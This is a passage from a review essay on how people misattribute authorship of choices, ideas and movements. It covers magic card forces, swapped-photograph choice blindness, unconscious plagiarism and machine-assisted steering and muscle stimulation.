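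The role people think they are playing probably has a large effect on whether they credit an action to themselves or to someone else. A facilitator has agreed not to contribute, so she is likely to treat any word that comes to her mind as a guess about what the client means. Wegner and colleagues give the example of a parent who helps a small child dress, thinks the child put on the mittens, and is puzzled the next day when the child cannot do it.

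People's wishes also affect these judgments, as they did when students judged their control over a light. Facilitators want the client to be the one speaking. If a facilitator admitted that the words were hers, she and the client's family would lose their conversations with the client. The yes-no participants had no such motive, yet they still attributed about a third of the influence on their answers to someone who had not heard the questions.

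## Forced cards and swapped photographs: choices people take for their own

In Wegner's yes-no experiments, people knew that their own fingers had pressed the key but were unsure who had chosen the answer. People can be wrong about a choice in more ways than about a movement. Suppose a woman in a restaurant thinks the waiter has brought her fish because she ordered it. She may be wrong about whether she chose, if her husband ordered for both of them while she was on the phone. She may be wrong about what she chose, if she asked for the chicken. Or she may have ordered the fish, but her order made no difference because the kitchen had only fish left and would have sent it anyway.

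Psychologists have produced all of these mistakes, mostly with tricks borrowed from magicians.

### A cut that changes nothing

In magic, forcing a card means making a spectator end up with it while he thinks he picked it freely. Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, distinguish forces that influence the spectator's choice from forces that leave his choice free but fix its outcome. They studied the Criss-Cross force, which fixes the outcome.

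Before the trick, the magician puts the card she wants the spectator to take on top of the deck. He lifts off as many cards as he likes and sets them down in a separate pile. She lays the remaining cards crosswise on top of his pile. After a short pause, she removes the upper pile, points to the card underneath and tells him to take "his" card. It is the card she put on top at the start. He would have got it wherever he cut, so the contingency between his cut and his card is zero.

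In the first experiment, in a university cafeteria, 30 people got the forced card. For another 30, the experimenter crossed the piles the other way round, so they received the card they had actually cut to. Before looking at the card, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how free they had felt to cut where they wanted and how much control they had felt over the card. Across both groups, freedom averaged 78.3 and control 46.8. Only two of the 30 people with a forced card realised that their cut had not determined it.

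Control ratings were about the same in the two groups. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 3.8 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did, which is moderate evidence of no difference. But the sample was so small that a true difference of nearly half a standard deviation in either direction would still fit the data.

Cutting a face-down deck gives little control even when the cut is real, which may be why people who thought they had picked the card gave an average rating of only 47. A real cut determines which card comes up, but nobody can aim for the queen of hearts. Many participants in the later experiments explained low ratings this way, saying that they could not see the card in advance or that the experimenter had told them which one to take. In the experiment, then, people with no influence over their card claimed about as much control as people with a little.

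Magicians think the trick works because the pause and a distracting question make the spectator lose track of the piles. The 91 magicians Pailhès and Kuhn surveyed rated these two factors highest, at about 80 points out of 100 each. The second experiment tested both factors with 90 people. The experimenter asked for the participant's name during the pause, stared silently at the deck for five seconds, or went straight on. Only four people saw through the trick, and they were spread across all three versions, so neither the question nor the pause was needed.

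In the third experiment, each card had a different number on its back, so anyone watching could see that the final card was the one that had been on top at the start. Five of 30 people worked this out. When the experimenter left out the cross and pointed at the original top card after the cut, 14 of 30 worked it out. Most of the others assumed that the card they were told to take was the one they had cut to, and many misremembered what the experimenter had done with the piles. Pailhès and Kuhn suggest that people replace an unfamiliar sequence with the familiar one, in which you cut the deck and get the card you cut to.

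Those who saw through the force reported less control over the card than those who did not, but felt about as free to cut where they liked, and they were right on both counts. Their ratings suggest that the control question did measure something, though the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

### One card in view

Olson (2015), in *Exploring Psychology with Magic*, tested a force that influences which card people choose. Olson, who is also a magician, stopped people on streets and campuses in Vancouver and asked them to pick a card by eye while he flipped through a deck in about half a second. He let one card show for longer than the others, so it was probably the only one they saw clearly.

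In 105 trials, 98% of people chose that card, including 8% who named the other card of the same value and colour, which Olson had removed from the deck. Of those who chose the card, 91% said they had felt free to choose any card. He asked 61 of them why they had picked it. More than half had no reason, and 19 said, accurately enough, that it was the only one they had seen clearly or that it stood out. The other ten gave wrong explanations. Most of these mentioned the card's bright colour, sometimes even when the card was black.

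It is debatable whether these people were wrong to think they had chosen, since they settled on a card themselves without being told which to take. But they were wrong about how open the choice was, because although there were 51 cards they could have picked in theory, in practice there was only about one.

### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, led people to think they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind each photograph to hand over the rejected face instead.

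The 118 people in the analysis saw 354 swaps and noticed 46 (13%) at the time. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had unlimited time. People with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but no more than 27% even when the two faces were dissimilar. Overall, the similarity of the faces made no detectable difference.

Afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who thought they had noticed something pick out any photographs that seemed suspicious. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps, counting every kind of detection and including people who also picked out photographs that had not been swapped.

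People who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, found these explanations as emotional, specific and confident as the ordinary ones. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with someone who picks a blonde woman, is handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, and says he chose her for her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original face, such as praise for a smile when the swapped-in woman looked solemn. Many could have been about either face because they mentioned something everyone has, such as a nose or a personality. So the experiment shows that some people easily invented reasons, but not that everyone who missed a swap did.

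The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often don't know what causes their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position as a reason. Many of their reasons must have been wrong, but the experiment couldn't show whose, whereas a swapped photograph can show that a particular person's reason is wrong. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), a reply to critics, presents photograph swapping as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research.

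Other researchers have obtained similar results. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. Johansson and colleagues had found detection rates of 32% and 37% in their own small computer-based versions with faces. Individuals varied widely. With neutral faces, 27 of the 60 missed all three swaps and eight caught all three.

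### Noticing and keeping quiet

A participant who notices a swap may say nothing because she thinks it rude to accuse the experimenter or assumes that the mistake was her own. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews showed people had not simply been afraid to speak up, according to a report on the website of the society's magazine, The Psychologist. The interviews offer some support for this. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment, and 84% of those who had noticed nothing said that they would have spotted such a swap. Many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned the truth, a reaction that someone who had kept quiet out of politeness would have had to fake.

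Interviews are still an imperfect check because, as Corneille and Lush noted, participants do not always admit what they knew. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) therefore measured pupil size, which participants can't easily control, to look for swaps that people had registered but not reported. Wu says this work suggests that some people who seem blind to a swap are covertly aware of it. However, pupils can also widen in response to something a person has not consciously noticed, so pupil size alone cannot show whether someone who reported no swap was aware of one.

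Wu's own experiment provides more direct evidence of people keeping quiet. He recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI-written answers and choose the better one, as companies have people do to train language models. Each participant judged 20 pairs. After four of them, participants saw the rejected answer on the next page, under a heading that labeled it as their choice, and were asked to justify it.

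Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 let all four pass. But when Wu also counted answers to a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants had shown some awareness that something was wrong. Nine people described the manipulation afterwards although they had not objected to any swap. Some may have worked it out only when the questionnaire prompted them, and others may have known at the time and carried on. Wu had admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on past tasks, and they may have been reluctant to object during a paid task.

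Participants may also have had only slight preferences between the answers, which would have left them little to remember or defend. Their choices agreed with those of earlier raters only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which suggests that many pairs were nearly equal in quality.

For authorship, it matters a great deal whether people missed the swap or noticed it and said nothing, because only a person who missed it has an illusion about what she chose. Wu argues that the difference does not matter for his purpose, because an unchallenged wrong label corrupts the training data either way. AI systems had written the answers, but ordinary survey software made the swaps, so the experiment does not show how people react when an AI system misreports their choice.

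### Political views and later preferences

According to Wu, people hold on to moral convictions only somewhat more firmly than to preferences between strangers' faces. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed people's answers on a survey about moral questions, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. Some of those who did not notice then defended the opposite of their original position. Wu also cites a 2013 study in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

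Swaps can affect later preferences too. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports earlier findings that people liked a rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their choice. A 2014 study by Johansson and others, which Wu cites, found that swapped faces influenced later choices. This may be because people infer what they like partly from what they believe they chose and from the reasons they have just heard themselves give. But a participant who noticed the swap and kept quiet might also want to seem consistent and so stand by what she had said.

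A change in someone's voting intention may also not change how they vote. In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2022), Olson, Cyr and colleagues persuaded 59 people that a machine could use artificial intelligence to read their preferences and deep-seated attitudes from their brains. The machine was a sham, and its readings of their attitudes to charity were random. About 80% of participants came up with reasons why the reading was right, and their stated attitudes shifted towards it, but the amount they donated did not change. The situation is close to an AI system telling people what they think, although the study used no AI system.

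### Numbers from a scanner

Magic can also make people disown a choice. In *Simulated thought insertion* (2016), Olson, Landry and colleagues told 60 people that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a mock-up of the kind laboratories use for rehearsals. Participants went through a realistic safety screening and calibration before lying down in it.

In the mind-reading task, each participant silently thought of a two-digit number and pressed a button. The researcher pretended to write down what the machine had detected. The participant then said the number aloud, and the researcher showed the same number on the clipboard. The mind-influencing task was the same, except that the researcher claimed to have written down a number that the machine would put into the participant's head. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted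 thoughts* (2016) suggests that the researcher wrote the number only after hearing it, using a bit of pencil lead hidden on the thumb.

Participants chose the number themselves in both tasks, but they reported less control over it and took longer to choose when they thought the scanner was influencing them. A second study replicated both results. In interviews, some people said that the number had "popped in", that a force had drawn them to it, or that a voice had dragged them away from the number they already had in mind.

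The lower ratings may be a sensible judgement based on false evidence. A participant who has just seen a machine's number match her own has good reason to think that it influenced her, however the choice felt. The researchers also excluded the few people who doubted the machine, so the results describe only those who believed in it. Participants may have chosen more slowly because the number felt less like their own, or because they were waiting for one to arrive.

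The interviews suggest that for some people the experience itself was different. But when people pick an arbitrary number, one tends to come to mind without any weighing of options, so the story about the scanner may have led participants to interpret this ordinary experience as an intrusion. The reports of a voice or a force are harder to explain this way, though work on phenomenological control has found that expectation can produce such experiences in suggestible people.

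*Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects* (Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar feeling about things people imagined. Experimenters told 60 healthy people that they might influence their imaginings through a weak electric current to the head, eye contact or a touch on the hand. All three set-ups made people feel some outside influence, about equally, and what the experimenters told participants mattered more than which set-up they used. *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations*, a later study comparing healthy people with patients who had a psychotic disorder, found the same in its healthy group. Participants could not tell better than chance when the experimenters had tried to influence them, but they felt a stronger influence on the trials where they assumed it.

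### Which mistakes the theories predict

| Experiment | What happened | What people tended to believe | Mistake about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock scanner | They picked the number themselves | The machine had a part in it | Whether they chose |
| Riffled deck | The magician made one card stand out | They could have picked any card | How freely they chose |
| Swapped photograph | They picked the other face | They picked this one | What they chose |
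| Criss-Cross force | Their cut had no effect on the card | Their cut decided the card | Whether the choice made a difference |

According to the comparator model, people feel that an action is their own when its result matches their prediction. This explains little about the scanner and card experiments. People in the scanner did not move until they had chosen, and the cards were face down, so nobody could predict which would come up. Pailhès and Kuhn note that most of the evidence linking prediction to the sense of agency comes from movement and touch.

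The model's prediction about the photographs is mostly wrong. Johansson and colleagues mention proposals that people simulate the result of a choice before making it, just as the motor system predicts the result of a movement. If so, someone who picks one face and receives another should notice the mismatch. The model could hold if the prediction were vague, since "a young woman with a nice face" would fit either photograph. But a vague prediction should still fail more often when the two faces look less alike, and similarity made no difference. This test is weak, because independent raters had scored the similar pairs 5.7 out of 10 for likeness and the dissimilar ones 3.4.

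Wegner's theory explains the scanner result better. The machine is a rival cause, so exclusivity fails and people feel less responsible for the number. The theory can also explain the middling ratings for the Criss-Cross force, because the cut comes before the card and seems to lead to it, but the experimenter's handling of the piles is a rival cause. The swapped photographs are a problem for Wegner too. The participant thought of one face and got another, so consistency fails and, on this theory, he should be less inclined to call the choice his.

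Both theories could explain the missed swaps if people remember their choice only faintly and fill in the rest from the available evidence. A photograph that the experimenter hands over as "your choice" is strong evidence, and cue integration would give it more weight than the memory. Cue integration also fits the finding that people given unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps, if the extra time gave them a firmer memory. To test this properly, researchers would need to measure how well each person remembers the chosen face and see whether that predicts who notices the swap.

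Johansson and colleagues give a simpler reason why people do not compare what they chose with what they got, which is that they usually have no need to. Someone who reaches for a bottle of beer very seldom ends up with a glass of milk. The researchers have no doubt that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

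## Other people's answers remembered as one's own

The people who defended a swapped photograph were wrong about a choice they had made seconds earlier. People can also mistake someone else's idea for their own, and this error may not appear until days later. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism.

### Effort that belongs to something else

People cannot observe their own thinking directly, so they have to judge from other signs whether an idea is theirs. Preston and Wegner proposed in *The Eureka Error* (2007) that effort is one of these signs. Someone working on a problem strains until the answer comes, and then relaxes. If people take this sequence as a sign that they found the answer, unrelated effort with the same timing should make them claim answers they did not find.

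In the first experiment, 26 women at Harvard came in pairs and sat in adjacent rooms. They took turns at 120 five-letter anagrams, such as OLCKC for "clock". Each anagram appeared on both screens for four seconds, and then the solution appeared for one second, whether or not anyone had solved it. Participants squeezed a handgrip whenever a red dot was on the screen, which could be during the anagram, the solution, both or neither. The two computers actually ran separately and only simulated the partner's turns.

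After five minutes on another task, participants took a surprise memory test. They sorted 170 words by whether each was new, from their partner's turns or from their own. For each word they assigned to their own turns, they also rated from 0 to 6 how sure they were that they had solved it. Preston and Wegner counted a word as plagiarised when a participant assigned a word from the partner's turns to their own and gave it a rating of 4 or more.

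The other experiments used lettering instead of the handgrip, either pale yellow on grey, which was hard to read, or black, which was easy. The table gives the percentage of the partner's words that participants claimed as their own.

| Experiment | People | Effort, then ease | Ease, then effort | Effort throughout | No effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handgrip | 26 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 6.2% |
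| Lettering | 51 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Lettering, no reminder | 58 with the next row | 10.0% | 7.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Lettering, reminder after each anagram | (as above) | 8.4% | 9.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Lettering, half the people warned at the start | 38 | 9.5% | 7.2% | not tested | not tested |

People claimed the most of their partner's words when the effort came with the problem and eased as the answer appeared. Squeezing throughout produced the fewest claims, so effort alone did not have this effect. In the second experiment, people who found the yellow letters harder to read also claimed more of the words that had changed from yellow to black (a correlation of 0.38). But the effect is small, at less than one extra word per person in each experiment if the computer spread the partner's words evenly over the patterns.

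In the third experiment, some participants had to report the colour of the letters after every anagram. Preston and Wegner conclude that attending to the source of the effort stopped people from misreading it. The figures support this only in part. Reporting the colour lowered claims after effort-then-ease from 10.0% to 8.4% but raised claims after ease-then-effort from 7.6% to 9.7%, so it removed the difference between the patterns without reducing plagiarism overall. A general warning at the start cut claims from 10.9% to 5.8% but left the difference between the patterns in place.

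Participants could also see the anagrams on their partner's turns, and may have solved some of them silently. A woman who did so would be right that she had found the answer and wrong only about whose turn it was. Preston and Wegner reply that people solved no more of their own anagrams in the effort-then-ease pattern, so they probably solved no more of their partner's either. This is a fair defence of the difference between patterns, but it does not show how many of the claims in the table were illusions. People solved about half the anagrams on their own turns, so silent solving could have been common.

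### Claiming ideas from a group

Research on unconscious plagiarism began with an experiment by Alan Brown and Dana Murphy in 1989. According to an article on the blog of SMU, a university in Texas, people in groups of four took turns naming sports, musical instruments, clothes or four-legged animals until each person had given four examples from every category. They then tried to write down their own examples, and 75% of participants included at least one of someone else's. In the last task, which The Marginalian (2014) also describes, they had to think of new examples that nobody in the group had given. Most of them wrote down at least one that another member had already given.

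Preston and Wegner put the usual rate of such errors at 3 to 9%, which sounds like a different result but isn't. Each person wrote down 16 examples. If each had an 8% chance of being someone else's, the chance that a person made at least one error would be

1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 0.74

So most people make the mistake, but they make it on a small share of their answers.

Some of those errors may not have been illusions. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required four answers for each category. Someone who remembered only three of her own might fill the last space with an example she knew was not hers.

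In Perfect and Stark's (2012) *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button, with each person giving four ideas per object. Immediately afterwards, everyone worked through three quarters of the group's ideas. They wrote three improvements to some ideas that would make them more likely to use the idea themselves, wrote three improvements to others for an older adult, and only imagined and rated the rest of these. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas. They were told not to guess and could leave spaces blank. A second experiment used ideas for improving student life and the university.

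Every participant heard 12 ideas from other people in each of the four sets. The table shows the average number of those 12 that she later wrote down as her own.

| What she did with the idea | Uses for objects (27 people) | Student life (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved it for herself | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| Improved it for an older adult | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Imagined it | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Nothing | 0.26 | 0.62 |

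Improving an idea made people much more likely to claim it, but imagining it made no reliable difference. In total, participants in the first experiment correctly recalled about nine of their own ideas and claimed about three and a half of other people's. So more than a quarter of the group's ideas that they wrote down as their own were someone else's. This rate is much higher than Brown and Murphy's, even though participants were free to leave blanks.

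It made no difference whom people improved the idea for, so they were not claiming ideas because they had fitted them to their own lives. Perfect and Stark also describe earlier experiments that tested other explanations. When people only imagined ideas that someone else had already improved, they did not claim more of them, so a richer idea is not the cause. Telling people that judges had rated an idea highly did not make them recall it as their own either, though the ratings did affect which old ideas they offered as new. People still claimed more of the ideas they had improved when the researchers offered money for avoiding plagiarism, and the effect grew with the delay before the test. In one experiment, improving ideas twice produced up to 13 times as many claimed ideas.

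Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini found in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* that distraction, perceptual similarity and the context in which people try to remember also affect how readily they take others' answers for their own. People can make the same mistake with a computer's answers. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

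### Source monitoring

Researchers usually explain these errors as failures of source monitoring, the process by which people infer where a memory came from based on its qualities. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the theory in 1993. Gingerich and Sullivan, reviewing two decades of research in *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), judge it the most plausible account of unconscious plagiarism.

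On this theory, people infer whose idea it was from the other details they remember, because the memory of an idea does not include who thought of it. A woman who remembers the idea of using a brick as a doorstop may also remember a man's voice, a face across the table, or turning the problem over in her mind. She concludes that the idea was his if she remembers the voice, and hers if she mainly remembers the mental work. This rule is usually right, because people usually do the mental work on their own ideas.

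In Perfect and Stark's procedure, remembering having worked on an idea is a poor sign of having thought of it. Each participant had thought up 16 ideas and improved 24 of other people's, so if she claimed every idea she remembered working on, 24 of the 40 would be someone else's. Participants did better than that, so they must have used other memories as well. Imagining an idea leaves a mental picture, which people do not easily mistake for a memory of inventing something. This would explain why imagining other people's ideas caused few extra errors.

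Source monitoring, like the sense of agency, involves inferring authorship from signs. But it happens after the event, when a person has only her memory to go on, even if she was clear at the time about who had the idea.

Source monitoring might explain the result of the anagram experiments without any feeling of authorship at the moment the word appeared. Preston and Wegner reject source confusion as an explanation because a distracted person should lose track of the source most often when the effort accompanies the answer, which is the word she later has to attribute. Their results do count against distraction, but source monitoring also predicts that people will claim a word if their memory of it contains traces of effort like those their own solutions leave. A squeeze that ends as "clock" appears might leave such a trace.

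### Giving ideas away

Most experiments on unconscious plagiarism ask people to recall only their own ideas, so the experiments can detect people claiming someone else's idea but not the reverse. Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs, with each person producing half the ideas, and asked them to recall both their own ideas and their partner's. Participants made both kinds of error, but they credited their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's.

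In the third experiment, participants reported everything that came to mind and marked which ideas answered the question. The results suggest that people credit their own ideas to a partner for two reasons. Their own ideas are easier to remember, so these come to mind even when they are trying to think of their partner's. They also check ideas less well before reporting them when remembering is hard. After a delay, both kinds of error became more common, entirely because people checked less well.

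So these memory errors are not simply self-serving. Hollins and colleagues contrast this with 1979 research by Ross and Sicoly, in which couples estimated how much of the housework each partner did, and the shares they claimed for themselves often added up to more than 100%. The two findings are compatible if people remember their own contributions better, since that would raise their estimate of their overall share even if they credited some ideas to the other person.

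Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas as their own. Improving ideas seems to reverse this pattern, since the opposite was true of ideas they had improved.

### Answers found online

People who look up a fact may overestimate how much they know, though they seldom claim to have discovered it. In 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments and concluded that searching online leads people to count information from the internet as their own knowledge.

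Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, had people answer general knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who used Google became more confident in their own memory, as well as in their ability to find information. In one of the studies, The Psychologist reports, they predicted higher scores on a second test, taken without Google, than the other participants did, but they scored no higher. This is stronger evidence than a confidence rating because the predictions could be checked against actual scores.

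Some of the gap between Ward's groups could come from the unaided group losing confidence. Answering hard questions from memory shows people how much they do not know. In two experiments, *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* found that a hard test made people lower their estimates of their knowledge, intelligence and memory. Using Google could have spared the other group this loss.

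*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compared people who searched the internet for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. Across four experiments, the searchers rated their ability to explain things higher. Neither group first took a test that could lower their confidence, so searching itself seems to raise it. This may be because searchers choose the search terms and the page, and so remember having worked something out, as people do after improving an idea, but that is only a guess.

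*Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation with nine experiments on explanations, translations and word searches, found that the effect of searching on people's judgements of their own knowledge depends on which cues are available while they search. This suggests that people infer what they know from the situation, and that searching does not always inflate their confidence.

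### A feeling at the time or an inference later

The best candidate for a principle covering both movement and thought is that people judge authorship by the timing of events. In I Spy, a word raised people's ratings only if they heard it shortly before the stop. In the anagram experiments, effort led people to claim more answers as their own only if it came before the answer and then eased. Cue integration could treat effort as another cue alongside intention and bodily sensation. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from four small experiments with one kind of puzzle, and effort made no reliable difference to what people claimed about anagrams on their own turns.

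The comparator model carries over less well. Preston and Wegner note that people feel less like the author of a sudden insight than of a solution they felt themselves approaching, which fits the idea that a thought seems self-made when it matches a prediction. But the light switch objection applies here too, because a person can sometimes predict her partner's answer.

When people improve someone else's idea and later remember it as their own, the mistake has to be explained by memory. A participant who writes down three ways to improve a doorstop has just heard someone else suggest it, so she has no reason to feel then that she thought of it. A week later, she remembers working on the doorstop but has forgotten his voice, and she mistakes the idea for her own. Theories of what acting feels like cannot explain this error, because it was absent during the act and grew with the delay.

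Preston and Wegner could have separated the two explanations by asking who had solved each anagram as soon as the answer appeared. They suggest studying feelings of authorship as they occur, but expect that people would seldom claim a partner's answer right after hearing it. If they are right, most of the false claims in their experiments arose later, from memory. When researchers ask about authorship would then matter a great deal for any shared intellectual work, including text written with a language model.

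## Moving and steering with machine help

In the experiments on shared ideas, the other contributor was a person, and people's memories of who had done what faded over days. A machine that shares a physical task acts in the same second as the person, as when a car corrects its driver's steering or a computer pulls a mouse pointer towards the button someone is aiming at. Experiments on such help seem to contradict each other. In some, people feel more in control when a machine overrides them, while in others they feel less in control the more the machine does.

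### Ignored key presses

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to steer a white dot into a square in a corner of a screen as quickly as possible. The dot moved by itself at a steady speed. Each key press turned it 10 degrees, clockwise for the right key and counterclockwise for the left. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after each press, and the delay stayed the same throughout a trial. After each trial, participants rated how much they had controlled the dot, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (a lot).

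On half of the 60 trials, every press took effect. On the other half, when the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer blocked any press that would have turned it further away. The researchers did not mention this help, saying only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of the participants' control.

| Delay | Presses the computer ignored | Did the help make people faster? | Did it raise felt control? |
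|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | Not detectably | Not detectably |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Yes | Yes |

At the longer delays, participants felt more in control when the computer ignored about half of their presses than when it carried out all of them. Only one of the 17 noticed that many presses had no effect on the dot as it moved to the square. Even at the shortest delay, when the computer ignored almost a third of the presses, no one's sense of control was detectably lower.

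This is hard for the comparator model to explain, because an ignored press produces a mismatch between the turn the student expects and what the dot does. Wen and colleagues suggest that people also infer control from the result, reasoning that if the dot got there quickly, they must have been controlling it. When the dot lags, it is hard to match each turn to a press, so people rely more on the result. Wen and colleagues take this as support for cue integration, but the pattern across delays supports it less than it seems to. At 100 milliseconds the help did not make people detectably faster, so even someone who judged by results alone would have given the same rating with and without help.

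But people did not judge their control by performance alone. With help, they steered the 400-millisecond dot at least about as well as they steered the 100-millisecond dot without help, yet they rated their control over it lower. Wen and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the direct effects of help and delay on ratings from their effects through performance. Help had no direct effect (0.00) and a small one through performance (0.13), while delay lowered ratings both directly (−0.25) and through performance (−0.11). The model fits the data perfectly only because it has five paths to explain five correlations, and it cannot show that success produced the feeling of control.

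How wrong the students were depends on what "under my control" means. Their key presses determined the dot's turns less than they thought. The computer let through mostly the helpful turns, so even random presses would have tended to move the dot towards the square, and reaching it was weaker evidence of how well a student had steered. But the dot also went where the students wanted more reliably, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by having something under control.

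### Success that people had not earned

Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, used luck to separate success from good steering. Participants steered a lagging dot past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and they succeeded only if it was white when the dot arrived. The steering was therefore almost the same on successful and failed trials, yet participants reported more control over the dot after a success. Shorter delays also raised their ratings, independently of the result. Since participants couldn't control the colour, the extra feeling of control probably came after the trial, when they learned the result.

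In 2007, Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene asked what happens when people can see that they did not earn their success. Their players used a mouse to slide a box along a track, catching Xs and avoiding Os that scrolled down the screen. In the "magic" condition, the computer counted a hit even when the box only came near an X. Wen and colleagues report that players' ratings of control followed their scores even when they knew that much of their success came from outside help. Metcalfe and Greene put more weight on how well players could tell, apart from their scores, when they were in control. Both can be true, because assisted points can raise a rating by less than earned points would. People who can see the help probably discount it in part.

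### Handing over the steps of a task

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, made the machine's share of the work obvious. In a flight simulator, 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, each watched an aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, the participant's aircraft had to change heading. The computer always detected the danger. The remaining three steps were to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, and press a button to engage it.

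| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Participants did nine trials at each level. After each trial, they estimated the time from when the new heading engaged to when a message showed whether it had resolved the conflict. The true delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. At the end of each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

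Ratings fell with each step up in automation, and estimates of the delay grew longer, which means binding weakened. The ratings involve no illusion, because someone who only presses the last button has contributed less than someone who worked out the heading.

Berberian and colleagues take the result as support for using binding to measure agency, because the two measures moved together within each person (an average correlation of −0.84 between estimated delay and rating). But each of those correlations comes from four points, and any two quantities that change steadily over four conditions will correlate strongly, whatever makes them change. At the fourth level, participants also made no movement, which can lengthen estimates by itself. That does not explain the differences among the first three levels, which all ended with the same button press, but choosing and setting a heading keep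 people busy, which may shorten their estimates by itself.

The ratings are easier to interpret. At the second level, people did the same manual work as at the first and had lost only the choice of heading, but they already felt less responsible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of how people interact with artificial agents, describes related findings in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they could choose among more alternatives and a weaker one when they followed coercive orders.

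Felt control may not fall in proportion to the help, however. In Coyle, Moore and colleagues' *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012), a computer gave people varying amounts of help, using techniques such as predictive mouse acceleration. People kept a strong sense of agency up to a certain amount of help and then lost a good deal of it. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for the claim that even a slight acceleration of the pointer reduces agency, but Coyle and colleagues describe a threshold. They found it in people's estimates of the time between an action and its result, not in what people said about their control. People who judge this interval to be shorter are said to show more binding, and binding can also vary for reasons other than the amount of help. In the paper's other experiment, people showed more binding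 when they gave a command by tapping their own arm than when they pressed a key, although the computer did no less of the work.

### A finger that moves early

A machine can also move a person's body. In electrical muscle stimulation, electrodes on the skin deliver a pulse that makes a muscle contract. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, used it to make people react faster than they could alone, and asked how early the machine could act while people still felt that they had caused the movement.

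Twelve people tapped a touchscreen with their ring finger as soon as a target appeared, 50 times each. On every trial, an electrical pulse bent the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling from the pulse. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

When the pulse came as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the average was 6.81, but by then the pulse saved no time, because people took about 267 milliseconds to tap without it. Between these extremes, ratings depended on the head start, meaning how much sooner the finger tapped than that person usually managed. Kasahara and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

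A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(G − t₀)))

Here A is felt agency, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and G is the head start in milliseconds. The parameter t₀ is the head start at which A falls to 0.5, and k sets how steeply A falls. For all participants together, t₀ was 77.6 and k was 0.017. The curve gives an A of 0.79 with no head start, 0.65 with 40 milliseconds, 0.49 with 80, and 0.20 with 160.

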